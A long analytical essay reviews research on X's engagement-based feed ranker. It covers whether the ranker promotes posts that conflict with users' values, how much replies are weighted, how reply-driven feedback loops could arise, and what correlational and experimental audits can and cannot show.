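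On Facebook, Agan and colleagues found that users favoured their own racial or religious group more in their engagement than in their considered ratings. On Twitter, users favoured their own political side more in their considered ratings than in their engagement. The Twitter result complicates the theory that engagement is a poor guide for rankers because people act on reflex. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, in which case giving people time to reflect won't remove it.

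They also tried a variation that took half a point off any tweet attacking the other side. Tweets the reader said yes to still ranked above those they were indifferent to, so the penalty only affected the order of tweets with the same answer. Attacks on the reader's opponents fell to 17% of political tweets, and the feed satisfied stated preferences just as well. That second result depends on there being only three possible answers. Someone who mildly wants a polite tweet and strongly wants a hostile one says yes to both, and the simulation then ranks the polite one higher. A finer scale might have shown that the penalty made the feed satisfy stated preferences less well.

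### Who answered, and under what conditions

The simulation's main weakness is its pool of tweets. Each person had only twenty, while a platform can choose from thousands of posts, and people who rejected the opposing tweets in their pool might have accepted more courteous ones. The ranker had already selected half of the pool for predicted engagement, so courteous opposing tweets may have been scarce.

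The sample was also younger and more Democratic than the regular Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. Of the participants, 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of those users, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. This matters most for the political results, because the ranker changed the mix of political tweets differently for left-leaning and right-leaning users.

Rating twenty tweets on a dozen questions is tiring, and tired people answer carelessly. The researchers inserted two tweets with an obvious political slant as attention checks and discarded the 15% of completed surveys that failed. Careless answers would mostly shrink the measured difference between the feeds, so fatigue explains a small effect better than a large one.

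The order of the questions is a bigger concern. Participants said whether they wanted a political tweet only after reporting how angry it was, how angry it made them, and whether it attacked anyone. Someone who has just described a tweet as hostile may be reluctant to say they want it. This could lower the ranked feed's scores more, because it had more hostile tweets. Asking a random half of the participants the preference question first would have shown whether the order affected their answers.

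Nor do people normally read Twitter by stopping to assess each tweet. And X has since replaced the ranker that the audit tested.

### Later tests

Other researchers have confirmed the findings about content more often than the findings about preference. Bouchaud and colleagues, studying Twitter at about the same time, also found more emotional tweets in the ranked feed than in a newest-first one. In an experiment on Bluesky announced by Northwestern University (2026), researchers built their own feeds and ran them for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Northwestern reports that their engagement-based feed, modelled on those of X and Meta, increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, relative to a newest-first feed. Special treatment of an owner's account could not explain this increase. The team surveyed participants weekly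 about their experience of the platform, which is a much broader question than whether they wanted a given post.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the closest later test on X, reported in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*. In late 2023 they tracked 243 users for a week, then restricted each person to the ranked feed for one week and the chronological feed for another, in random order. Average satisfaction was 3.21 with the ranked feed and 3.23 with the chronological one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Users were more satisfied in the first week (3.38), when they could switch freely between feeds. One would expect a near-tie in overall satisfaction if the ranker improves most of the feed slightly and makes the political part worse.

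Wang and colleagues also found that news in the ranked feed came from less extreme sources. This and the finding that the ranker favours partisan tweets could both be true, because Wang and colleagues scored only the outlets that tweets linked to and ignored political tweets without a news link. In the 2023 audit, tweets in the ranked feed had about a quarter as many links as those in the newest-first feed. A ranker could easily show fewer articles from partisan outlets and more angry remarks with no article attached. Wang and colleagues also found that the ranked feed's news was less in line with users' politics, which agrees with the 2023 audit.

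Users' behaviour still favours the ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to one of X's two feeds for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological to the ranked feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. X's ranked feed may therefore cause lasting changes as well as the brief changes of feeling that participants reported tweet by tweet, although earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on hostility between parties.

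People answer differently again when asked about feeds in general. In a US poll, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% chose algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological. Respondents were judging the idea of an algorithmic feed, and many may have been thinking of "the algorithm" described in news reports. Participants in the Twitter audit also knew that the study was about an algorithm, but they judged individual tweets, and the survey didn't label which feed each one came from. The study in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) asked people both to choose between whole feeds and to rate individual posts.

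None of these later studies repeats the comparison that produced the +0.06 and the −0.18, so the evidence that users want angry political posts less still comes mainly from one sample from February 2023. There is now fairly broad evidence that a ranker amplifies those posts.

### Wanting a post and sharing its values

Asking users whether they want each post can reveal problems that a values questionnaire would miss. A rambling, insulting tweet in defence of wildlife scores high for preservation of nature, so an audit of general values would count it as a good match for a conservationist, but if asked, she can say she doesn't want it. Many posts, such as a repeated joke or news of a team she doesn't support, express hardly any of Schwartz's values, but users still have opinions about them. Asking users directly also removes the need for a model to predict how they would read each post.

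A user can judge only the tweets she is shown. If the ranker places every tweet about a local election too low for her to see, her answers about the remaining tweets won't show that anything is missing. Epstein and colleagues could detect such omissions because their baseline was the in-network inventory.

A user can also say yes to one post without giving up another. She might say yes to each of ten tweets about a celebrity's divorce and still not want all ten in a row. In their study of young adults, Kim and colleagues addressed this by having participants divide coins among posts, so that giving more to one left fewer for the others.

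The values audit and the post-by-post survey are most likely to give different results for posts that are hostile towards opponents. Stanford University (2026) says the audit revealed a "fundamental value misalignment" between X's feed and its users, yet Twitter's users wanted 65% of the tweets that an earlier version of the ranker selected for them. A man who ranks tolerance among his top values may still say he wants a tweet ridiculing the other party. The survey would record him as satisfied, but his answers to a values questionnaire would give an auditor reason to doubt that.

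## Do replies cause the mismatch?

A man who values tolerance may read a post mocking the other party because he enjoys it, or because he wants to argue with it. Epstein and colleagues propose that arguments mislead X's ranker. They describe a feedback loop with four steps:

1. A user comes across a post that conflicts with their values.
2. The user replies to object.
3. The ranker learns that this user tends to reply to posts of this kind, and predicts more replies to similar ones.
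4. Predicted replies count heavily in the score, so more such posts reach the user, who then has more to object to.

The researchers think the loop is stronger for Democrats, who they believe see many posts on X that conflict with their values. Epstein was less sure of the reason in an interview with 404 Media. He suggested that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with.

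### What people liked, reposted and replied to

For 24 hours after the feeds were collected, a browser extension recorded which posts participants viewed, liked, reposted and replied to. Epstein and colleagues estimated which values were associated with each action and compared them with participants' own values. The last row of the table repeats the scores for what the ranker amplified.

| Alignment with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
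|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Replies | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Amplification by the ranker | −0.229 | −0.041 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Stanford HAI wrongly reports that users are "more likely to engage with content they disagree with". Only replies come close to fitting that description, and they made up 6.8% of engagement. In their own article for general readers, republished by Stuff, the researchers correctly say that people engage with many posts whose values they share.

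On that account, people also comment more often on posts they disagree with than on posts they agree with, but the scores hardly support this. By the conversion used earlier for amplification, Democrats' replies favoured the value they cared about less in 52% of pairs, and Republicans' replies did so in 48%, so replies were almost unrelated to people's values.

These scores are based on very few replies. The analysis used 961 engagement events with value labels, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those events were replies, there were about 65, or perhaps 30 from each party. The researchers had to estimate a ranking of 19 values from these, so a few people who replied often could have changed the ranking.

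If the replies contained no information, the estimated order would be random. Assuming, as in the earlier example, that the average correlation between two users' value orders is 0.4, a random order would give the group an average score at least as far from zero as −0.070 nearly two times in three. The contrast between replies and reposts is more convincing, because a random order would very rarely produce a score as high as 0.408.

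Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that future work must test the loop causally and with much more data. In their popular account, they are bolder and call the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun".

Even if the reply scores are accurate, they are too mild to explain the ranker's behaviour. A ranker that reproduced a mix of users' likes, reposts and replies should conflict with their values no more than their replies do. But amplification scored lower than replies for both parties. Noise in the reply data could explain some of the gap, since it tends to pull such scores towards zero. The ranker may also have learned from behaviour that the researchers didn't analyse, such as clicks and time spent, or from other users' behaviour.

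The rarity of replies also limits how strong a personal loop can be. Let s be the number of conflicting posts a day that the ranker would show a user who never replied. Let r be the share of conflicting posts that the user replies to, and m the number of further conflicting posts that each reply brings. Each conflicting post then leads to k = r × m others, which lead to more in turn. If k is below 1, the daily number settles at:

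conflicting posts = s / (1 − k)

The loop increases the number of conflicting posts by a quarter when k is 0.2 and doubles it when k is 0.5. k must reach 1 for the number to keep growing until the feed is full, which would be the "runaway" loop that Epstein and colleagues describe.

About 65 replies among 31,536 recorded views would be a reply rate of 0.2%, though the true rate may be higher because some replies had no value labels. At that rate, each reply would have to bring 250 more conflicting posts to double the number a person sees. For someone who replies to 5% of conflicting posts, ten more per reply would be enough. A feedback loop driven by people's own replies should therefore mainly affect those who argue a lot.

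### Why people reply

There is better evidence that people engage with posts because they disagree with them. Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz named this the confrontation effect in a 2024 paper. People usually avoid information that contradicts their politics, so the effect reverses the usual pattern. ERIM's *Outrage Drives Online Users to Engage with Ideology Inconsistent Political Content*, an abstract of a talk on the research, describes the main experiments, in which the researchers paid to show political posts on Facebook to over half a million Americans. People were more likely to engage with a post for a cause that clashed with their ideology than with a post for one that matched it.

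The posts concerned gun control, Obamacare and Donald Trump, according to The Star's *Study* (2024). Liberals, for example, engaged more with posts supporting Trump than with posts criticising him. Mochon told PsyPost that in some situations users were four times more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. A controlled follow-up with 1,001 online participants extended the work to vegetarianism. Mochon and Schwartz attribute the effect to outrage. Mochon says in Tulane University's *Rage clicks* that people "are strongly driven to voice their outrage" at those they disagree with.

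These experiments recorded real behaviour on a large scale, but their results don't apply directly to X. The posts were advertisements on divisive subjects, whereas much of a For You feed comes from accounts the user chose to follow. Facebook also lets people react with an angry face, while a like on X is a heart. That may be one reason likes on X went mostly to agreeable posts.

A clash of ideology is also different from a clash of values. A post calling for gun control after a school shooting expresses the value of societal security. If a conservative who ranks that value first replies angrily that the law would leave families defenceless, his reply is a political confrontation, but the audit would count it as engagement with a post that matches his values. The opposite error could occur if a woman who ranks caring first and achievement last congratulated a former colleague on a promotion.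 Her reply would count towards misalignment although she objected to nothing. Epstein and colleagues analysed the values in the posts that people replied to, not the tone of the replies, so their data can't distinguish objections from congratulations.

Some researchers regard replies as a good signal. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* classes them as slow, deliberate engagement, because the user has to read the post, write something and defend a position. It found that, among tweets about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up 46.4% of engagement with tweets linking to credible sources, but only 33.0% with tweets linking to low-credibility sources. In its simulation of Twitter's 2023 ranker, changing the weights did little to narrow the exposure gap between the two kinds of source, and sometimes widened it.

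If the simulation's result is right, a platform that gives replies less weight to reduce anger might not become more accurate and could become less so. But the simulation treats every reply as thoughtful, even though an insult takes only seconds to type. It also measured the credibility of sources, which has no direct connection with whether posts match users' values.

### Engagement across the platform

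The ranker may also have learned which values to favor from other users' engagement. Epstein and colleagues estimated which values went with high total likes, reposts and replies on the posts in participants' inventories. They used the logarithms of these totals so that a post with 100,000 likes wouldn't outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. The values that attracted likes and reposts across the platform matched participants' own values less well than the values in posts they personally liked and reposted. The platform-wide values also matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

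This supports a rival explanation that doesn't need a personal loop. A ranker of this type trains one model on everyone's behaviour, and where it has little data on a user, it tends to predict what people in general would do. If the most active users of X like posts about order and tradition, the ranker will promote such posts widely, even to a Democrat who has never replied to anything. The gap between the parties would then come from the tastes of the most active users.

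Epstein and colleagues combine the two explanations. They suggest that Republicans come across more posts that suit them and reply to those, so the loop affects them less. Either explanation could also be true without the other. The ranker should serve people who rarely reply better than it serves others if users' own replies are responsible, but about as badly if the crowd is.

However, the ranker partly determines the platform-wide totals, because a post shown to a million people will collect more likes than an equally appealing post shown to a thousand. If the ranker promotes posts about rule conformity for reasons other than engagement, those posts will still end up with high totals, and engagement will look like the cause of the promotion when it was partly the result.

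### How much a reply counted

Both the personal loop and the crowd explanation depend on how the ranker weighs different kinds of engagement. The weights Twitter published in 2023 were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, so a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that a reply the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like. An early report by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, put a reply at 27 reposts rather than 13.5. The Knight First Amendment Institute says Twitter updated the file listing the weights once, soon after releasing it. That update may explain the difference.

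Suppose the ranker is choosing between two posts for a user. Post A is a photograph of a neighbour's new puppy, with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply. Post B is a sneering remark about the user's home town, with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Counting only these two actions, the 2023 weights give:

post A = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 13.5 = 0.077

post B = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.145

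Post B ranks well above post A, the puppy, although the user is far more likely to respond in some way to post A. The formula has no term for a reply's tone, so a predicted insult adds as much to the score as a predicted compliment.

The factor of 27 still exaggerates the influence of replies, because they are much rarer than likes. *Engagement Weight Calculator* quotes Twitter's explanation that it first set the weights so that each type of engagement contributed a nearly equal amount to the score. As a rough check, the audit's figures imply that 68 of every 1,000 engagement events would be replies. At 13.5 points each, they would contribute 918 points. If the other 932 events were all likes, at 0.5 points each, they would contribute 466. Replies would then contribute about twice as much as likes, which is a lot for such a rare action but far less than 27 times as much.

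That calculation assumes the 2023 weights still applied in autumn 2024, when Epstein and colleagues collected their data. Nobody outside X can confirm this. X released more code in 2025, and Bekavac and Mayer traced it backwards from the finished feed to see what determined each step. They found 13 points where the code depended on models, services, lists or settings that X had not released. The ranking was among the parts that outsiders could inspect least.

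### What X has changed

In January 2026, X published the code for its current ranker, which uses a transformer adapted from xAI's language model Grok. In August it also published the weights the ranker gives to predicted engagement. The weight on a reply had fallen to 5 while the weight on a like was still 0.5, so a predicted reply now counted ten times as much as a predicted like. With these weights, the replies' share of the total in the rough calculation above would fall from two-thirds to about two-fifths.

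When the viewer and the author follow each other, the August code also raises the reply weight for the author's original posts by 15, to 20. The table applies these weights to the same two posts.

| Score from likes and replies | Post A (puppy) | Post B (sneer) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 weights | 0.077 | 0.145 |
| August 2026 weights, neither author a friend | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| August 2026 weights, friend wrote post A | 0.090 | 0.060 |
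| August 2026 weights, friend wrote post B | 0.060 | 0.210 |

The lower weight removes post B's lead, and the boost ranks a friend's puppy post above a stranger's sneering post. But a friend's sneering post gains the most, because the boost multiplies the chance of a reply. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* makes the same point about the code, which does little for a friend's post that is unlikely to get a reply.

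Taps on "not interested" also lower a post's score. Social Media Today listed their weight in August as −43. If the user had even a 0.1% chance of tapping that button on post B, the post's score would fall by 0.043, which is most of the 0.060 it would get when written by a stranger. Posts that provoke angry replies probably get more of these taps too, so their net advantage is smaller than it would be from the reply weight alone.

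Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, responded to the audit on 18 August. "This is no longer true," he wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media. He said that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that the company knew angry replies made people see more of it. According to Bier, X gave that prediction "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post" in July, and this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

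The first part of this statement is the most direct support for the loop so far. Bier had access to X's internal data, and he described the third and fourth steps as something the company already knew. But he was talking about anger, and a post can anger people without conflicting with their most important values. He also gave no figures on how much of the ragebait came from each person's own replies and how much from everyone else's.

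Bier's account of the remedy is harder to accept, because the published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which multiplies it by four, not fifteen. He had also described the change differently when he announced it on 13 July. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes him calling it a "small tweak" to show people's posts to their mutual follows more often, because replies from strangers had made the reply section feel like a "battleground".

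An order-of-magnitude cut means about nine in ten ragebait posts disappeared. The boost doesn't lower any post's score, so it could displace ragebait only by filling the feed with friends' posts. That might work for someone with hundreds of mutual follows, but someone with three would notice little difference. The reduction in the basic reply weight from 13.5 to 5 might have reduced ragebait more, but Bier didn't mention it, and X hasn't published when it made that change. Bier also didn't define ragebait or explain how X measured it.

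No published audit appears to have compared feeds from before and after July. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reported that X had not formally responded to the research. Its reporter wrote that "my feed suggests otherwise", but that is one person's impression. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said in an interview relayed by Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* that people can now run the ranker themselves. Researchers could use it to score the same posts with different reply weights, but they would still have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders can't confirm this.

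A lower reply weight might not end the loop. X's system also uses each person's past replies to search for candidate posts and to predict every other action. A user who argues about immigration every evening could therefore keep receiving posts about it even if the reply weight were zero, provided the ranker predicted that the user would click on them or spend time reading them. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from a German media research institute, argues, without testing the claim, that nobody at X has to instruct the ranker to favour anger because it can learn from the data that anger keeps people on the platform.

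## What a correlational audit can and cannot show

Epstein and colleagues looked for the mismatch and its causes with a correlational audit, in which they compared feeds, users and posts without changing what anyone saw or did. Such an audit can show that a feed differs from a baseline. Readers often think it shows more, and the abstract makes this more likely by describing engagement as "likely causing" the algorithm to learn misaligned values. The table separates four claims that are easy to confuse.

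| Claim | Comparison that would support it |
|---|---|
| The ranked feed holds more posts that conflict with users' values than the baseline does | Both feeds, recorded at the same time and labelled in the same way |
| The ranker selects those posts because of what they express | Posts that express different values but are otherwise alike |
| Training on engagement is the reason | Two rankers that differ only in what engineers trained them to predict |
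| Users are worse off | Similar users who receive different feeds, and a measure of how well off they are |

Each claim can be true while those below it are false. For example, a ranker might favour posts about tradition because an engineer wrote a rule to promote them, and users might be glad of it. Epstein and colleagues recorded both feeds together, so their data can support the claim about what the feed contains, at least for posts from followed accounts. The earlier doubts about priorities that most users share still apply. They didn't collect the evidence needed for the other three claims.

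### How a post's values become linked to its rank

The auditors want to know whether the values a post expresses affect its place in the feed. But the post's author, topic, popularity and format (text, photograph or video) may each be a confounder, a common cause that affects both the values expressed and the rank. For example, a police department posts mainly about law and order, often with body-camera footage, and the ranker may promote its posts because the user tends to watch videos to the end. Rule conformity would then be correlated with a high rank even if it had no effect on rank.

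In an invented example, a ranker promotes 30% of videos and 10% of text posts, whatever they express.

| Posts in the inventory | Videos | Text posts | Share promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that express rule conformity | 60 | 40 | 22% |
| 100 that express caring | 20 | 80 | 14% |

An auditor who ignored format would report that this ranker favours rule conformity over caring, but would find no difference when comparing videos with videos and text with text. The main regression in the X audit does not include a post's format, topic, author or popularity.

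Real rankers do respond to such features. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared the tweets on 463 volunteers' screens with everything that the accounts they followed had published. Tweets from accounts with fewer than 576 followers appeared about twice as often as their share of the published tweets would predict, while tweets from accounts with more than 110,000 followers appeared 10% less often than predicted. Tweets from accounts in the same small cluster of the follower network as the user also appeared about twice as often as expected.

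Gauthier and colleagues found that posts by news organisations were 58% less common in X's ranked feed than in its chronological feed in 2023, probably in part because strangers' posts took some of the space. If news outlets write more about wars and climate change than other accounts do, a ranker that demotes outlets will also seem to demote the values of universal concern and preservation of nature. Epstein and colleagues found small demotions of both values.

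Some confounders are easy to deal with. An auditor can control for the author by comparing posts from the same person, for example by checking whether a columnist's posts about tradition rank higher than her posts about caring. Popularity is harder to control for. Posts that praise tradition may collect likes because of what they express, and the ranker may promote them because of those likes. If so, an auditor who holds popularity fixed removes part of the effect under study. Popularity is also partly a result of rank, as with the platform-wide totals discussed earlier. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* makes the related point that researchers can't separate engagement from exposure without knowing how many people saw a post and who they were.

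One result from the Twitter audit shows how a correlation can mislead. Tweets with the highest reply rates, above 1.67%, were 97% less common on volunteers' timelines than in the pool. This would refute the theory that replies drive the mismatch if the ranker was avoiding tweets because they provoke replies, but there are other possible explanations. Bouchaud and colleagues suggest that Twitter stopped recommending popular tweets to make room for new ones. Causation could also run the other way. If the ranker shows a tweet to almost nobody except the author's friends, the tweet will have few views and a high reply rate.

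The phrase "because of what they express" is ambiguous. A ranker can favour tradition without processing any text, if people with histories similar to the user's engage with posts about tradition. A company could then truthfully deny that its system assesses values. Whether or not the ranker processes text, the cleanest test would give it two versions of a post that have the same author, format and like count and differ only in the value they express.

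Showing that engagement training is responsible requires yet another comparison, because the gap between a ranked feed and a chronological one also reflects quality filters and, as may have happened with Musk's tweets, boosts for particular accounts.

Engagement data can indicate what a ranker would learn, but the evidence here conflicts. Bouchaud and colleagues found that toxic tweets, those with insults, threats or obscenities, received more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other tweets. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports that political posts on X received more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts received no more than moderate ones. If the second finding is right, a ranker trained on engagement might promote political posts in general,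 including hostile ones. The two teams defined hostility differently, so both findings could be right.

### Where the baseline and the sample can mislead

The accounts a person follows are a weaker baseline than they seem, because earlier ranking influenced which ones they chose to follow. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers found that posts by conservative accounts would be 60% more common in these users' chronological feeds than in those of people who had not switched.

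An audit usually understates a ranker's total effect because past ranking has already changed the baseline. Suppose that, if a woman had never had a ranked feed, 10% of the posts from the accounts she followed would conflict with her values. After years of ranking, she follows different accounts and the figure is 15%. In her ranked feed, it is 18%. An audit compares 18% with 15% and reports an increase of a fifth, but the ranker has raised the figure by four-fifths, from 10% to 18%. Milli and colleagues note that if people learn to write posts that the ranker rewards, those posts also become more common in the baseline.

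The ranker may also have led people to follow accounts that suit them, which would make it partly responsible for the positive alignment between users' values and their inventories. Epstein and colleagues attribute that alignment to users' choices of whom to follow. Neither they nor Gauthier and colleagues measured how ranking had changed the values expressed by the accounts people follow, so the net direction of this bias is unknown for values, though it is fairly clear for conservative content on X.

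The audit by Epstein and colleagues probably also misses some conflict because it left out posts from strangers. Such posts made up about 37% of the timelines in the Twitter audit, whose volunteers were mostly French. For far-left volunteers, far-right tweets were 4.2 times as common among strangers' tweets as among tweets from accounts they followed, and for volunteers on the left and centre-left, the ratio was 3.7. In the X experiment, which included strangers' posts, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' ranked feeds and 5.4% in their chronological feeds. For Republicans and independents, the shares were 54.2% and 52.4%. Political leaning is only a rough guide to values, but if strangers' posts clash with users' values as often as with their politics, the audit by Epstein and colleagues understates the conflict, especially for Democrats.

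Epstein and colleagues collected each feed only once, so one person's feed will come from a quiet hour and another's from a heated one. In an average over hundreds of people, this mostly adds noise. Slower changes are a bigger problem. In the Twitter audit, toxic tweets were 32% more common on timelines than in the pool around Christmas 2022 and 49% more common a few weeks later, though the set of volunteers had also changed. A single collection also can't detect a feedback loop.

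The number of posts collected from each feed also matters. In their May 2024 study, Epstein and colleagues requested about 210 posts from each For You feed. The median participant in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues viewed 94 posts in a whole day. If the later audit collected as many posts per feed as the May 2024 study, it counted as promoted many posts that users would never have reached. It then understates the conflict users encounter if the most conflicting posts are near the top of the feed, and overstates it if they are near the bottom. Bouchaud and colleagues avoided this problem by recording only what appeared on the screen.

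People who install a browser extension for researchers are unusual, but nobody knows which way this biases the results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 17,095 people installed one, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and 62% of those were Democrats or leaned that way. Bouchaud and colleagues recruited through newspapers, radio and online advertisements, and got too few far-right volunteers to analyse. These extensions also work only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

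Epstein and colleagues studied one platform in the weeks before a presidential election. If posts that conflict with people's values are mostly political, the audit probably overstates the conflict in an ordinary month. The results also may not apply to other platforms. In the X experiment, political posts made up 50% of the ranked feed and 47% of the chronological one, so ranking slightly increased their share. By contrast, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) found that people on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 saw more political content after moving to a chronological feed.

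### Why a description can still be useful

An auditor can reply that users receive these posts whatever the cause. If a feed leaves out much of what people care about, they miss it just as much when the ranker is selecting for video. Bouchaud and colleagues take roughly this position. They compare what timelines showed with what people had subscribed to, and say they don't claim to unravel feedback loops. A company is also responsible for its product's side effects, and it may not know about them until outsiders measure them.

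This is a good reason to publish descriptive audits and to ask a company to explain any large mismatch they find, but it is a poor basis for choosing a remedy. In the invented example, reducing the weight on replies would not help posts about caring, while reducing the advantage of video would help them immediately. A regulator who ordered the wrong change might also conclude from its failure that the problem couldn't be fixed.

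### Studies that changed the feed

To learn about causes, researchers have to change something and compare people who got the change with similar people who didn't. Starting in 2016, Twitter kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed, which made such a comparison possible. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared these users with a random sample of people with ranked feeds. They counted how many people in each group saw at least one tweet from a given party's legislators between April and August 2020. In six of seven countries, ranking increased the reach of the main right-wing party more than that of the main left-wing one. In Canada, people with ranked feeds were 167% more likely than the others to see a tweet from the Conservatives, and 43% more likely to see one from the Liberals.

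When Huszár and colleagues measured each politician separately, however, they found no significant link between party and amplification. The two results are compatible because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians in one party both reach the same 100 people without ranking. With ranking, each reaches 200 people, and nobody sees both. Each politician's reach has doubled, but the party's has risen from 100 to 400. In another party, two politicians each reach 100 people without ranking, and nobody sees both. With ranking, both reach the same 200 people. Each politician's reach has again doubled, but the party's is still 200. Someone auditing a feed for conflicts with users' values faces a similar choice between counting conflicting posts and counting the people who see at least one.

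Huszár and colleagues don't claim an unbiased estimate of what ranking causes, even with random assignment and nearly two million people a day in the chronological group. People with chronological feeds still saw tweets that others had found through ranking and passed on. This makes the two groups more alike, so the true effect is probably larger than the measured one. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve the ranker, so the experiment changed the ranker it was testing.

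Guess and colleagues randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 election. Besides the changes in use and in untrustworthy content described earlier, people on Facebook saw less uncivil content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for that null result. Their experiment had 4,965 participants, about 1,200 of whom used X's chronological feed at the start. Those in this group who switched to the ranked feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of opinions about policy and current events. Switching the ranked feed off had no such effect on people who started with it. The researchers suggest that people keep following the accounts that ranking led them to, so its effect persists after it is turned off. But people who had chosen a chronological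 feed before the study may also differ from everyone else in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

These three experiments show how a whole ranker changes feeds, and two also show how it affects people. The X experiment found no significant change in users' well-being or in hostility between parties. None of the three can show which part of the ranker caused the effects.

Test accounts can get closer to showing what causes a feed to change. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (2023) mentions two audits in which researchers used automated accounts to compare Twitter's ranked and chronological timelines. A researcher can go further by pairing two accounts that follow the same people and like the same posts, and having only one reply to posts about immigration. Any lasting difference between their feeds, beyond what two identical accounts would show, comes from the replies. However, Bouchaud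 and colleagues point out that earlier test-account studies on Twitter used eight accounts, and that fake users are hard to make lifelike. Fake users also have no values for a feed to conflict with, and a feed can't make them worse off.

Researchers can use a browser extension to re-rank real users' feeds, changing one thing about them. Piccardi and colleagues did this with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and published the study in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their extension intercepted each feed before it appeared, and a language model identified posts that expressed hostility between parties or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension spent seven days moving these posts far down the feed for some participants and adding more of them for others.

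People who saw fewer such posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys within the feed, anger fell by 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by 5 in the second. The changes in emotion no longer showed up in a survey after the experiment.

This is strong evidence that hostile posts affect the people who read them, at least briefly. Most participants said they noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But this evidence doesn't show why X's ranker selected the posts.

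Stray and colleagues used the same technique to test five alternative ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Hostility between parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations, but an index of how positive people's experiences on the platforms were also fell, by 0.04. Whether users appear worse off can therefore depend on which question they are asked.

The researchers in these studies switched rankers on or off or rearranged the results, but none randomly varied what a platform's ranker was trained to predict. Companies can vary the training goal, and at least one has. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, added answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" to the training of their ranker.

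Users' answers about satisfaction are so scarce, at most about one per 10,000 views, that clicks and watch time would normally outweigh them in training. The engineers therefore gave the model a separate set of parameters to learn from the answers. Li and colleagues report that satisfaction rose in tests on live users. The ranker still learned from behaviour, and the engineers measured satisfaction rather than general values. However, a platform could use the same method to test whether engagement training causes a conflict with users' values.

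### An experiment on the feedback loop

A platform could test whether replies create a feedback loop by temporarily showing some people extra posts that conflict with their values. If the theory is right, some of them will reply to object, and the ranker should keep sending them more such posts than it otherwise would, even after the extra ones stop. This effect should disappear if the ranker can't learn from those replies.

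Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report an experiment that could serve as a model. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms gave a ranking bonus to clips in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. During a campaign of about a week, randomly chosen users could receive one boosted clip between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks afterward.

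Luo and colleagues conclude that the clips revealed an unmet interest in celebrities, which the ranker then catered to. As evidence, they report that the ranker gave more weight to related videos after the bonus had ended. The effect is very large for a single clip of under thirty seconds, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect. The design is still good, because a bonus that has ended can't directly affect what people see.

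A test of the reply loop could work as follows:

1. Users complete the values questionnaire. For each user, researchers define a conflicting post as one that strongly expresses a value the user cares about less than the average user does, or that attacks one the user cares about more. Comparing users with the average prevents priorities that nearly everyone shares from deciding the result.
2. For one week, a random half of the users receive about ten extra conflicting posts a day.
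3. From the start of that week, and for a random half of each group, the platform removes the user's own replies from the history that the ranker uses and from the data that engineers train it on. Likes, clicks and viewing time stay in.
4. The extra posts stop. For the next six weeks, researchers record each feed, label the user's replies as objections or not, and ask whether the user wants the posts.

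The invented results below are what one would expect if the loop exists.

| Conflicting posts per 100 after the extra posts stop | Received extra posts | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker learns from the user's replies | 24 | 20 |
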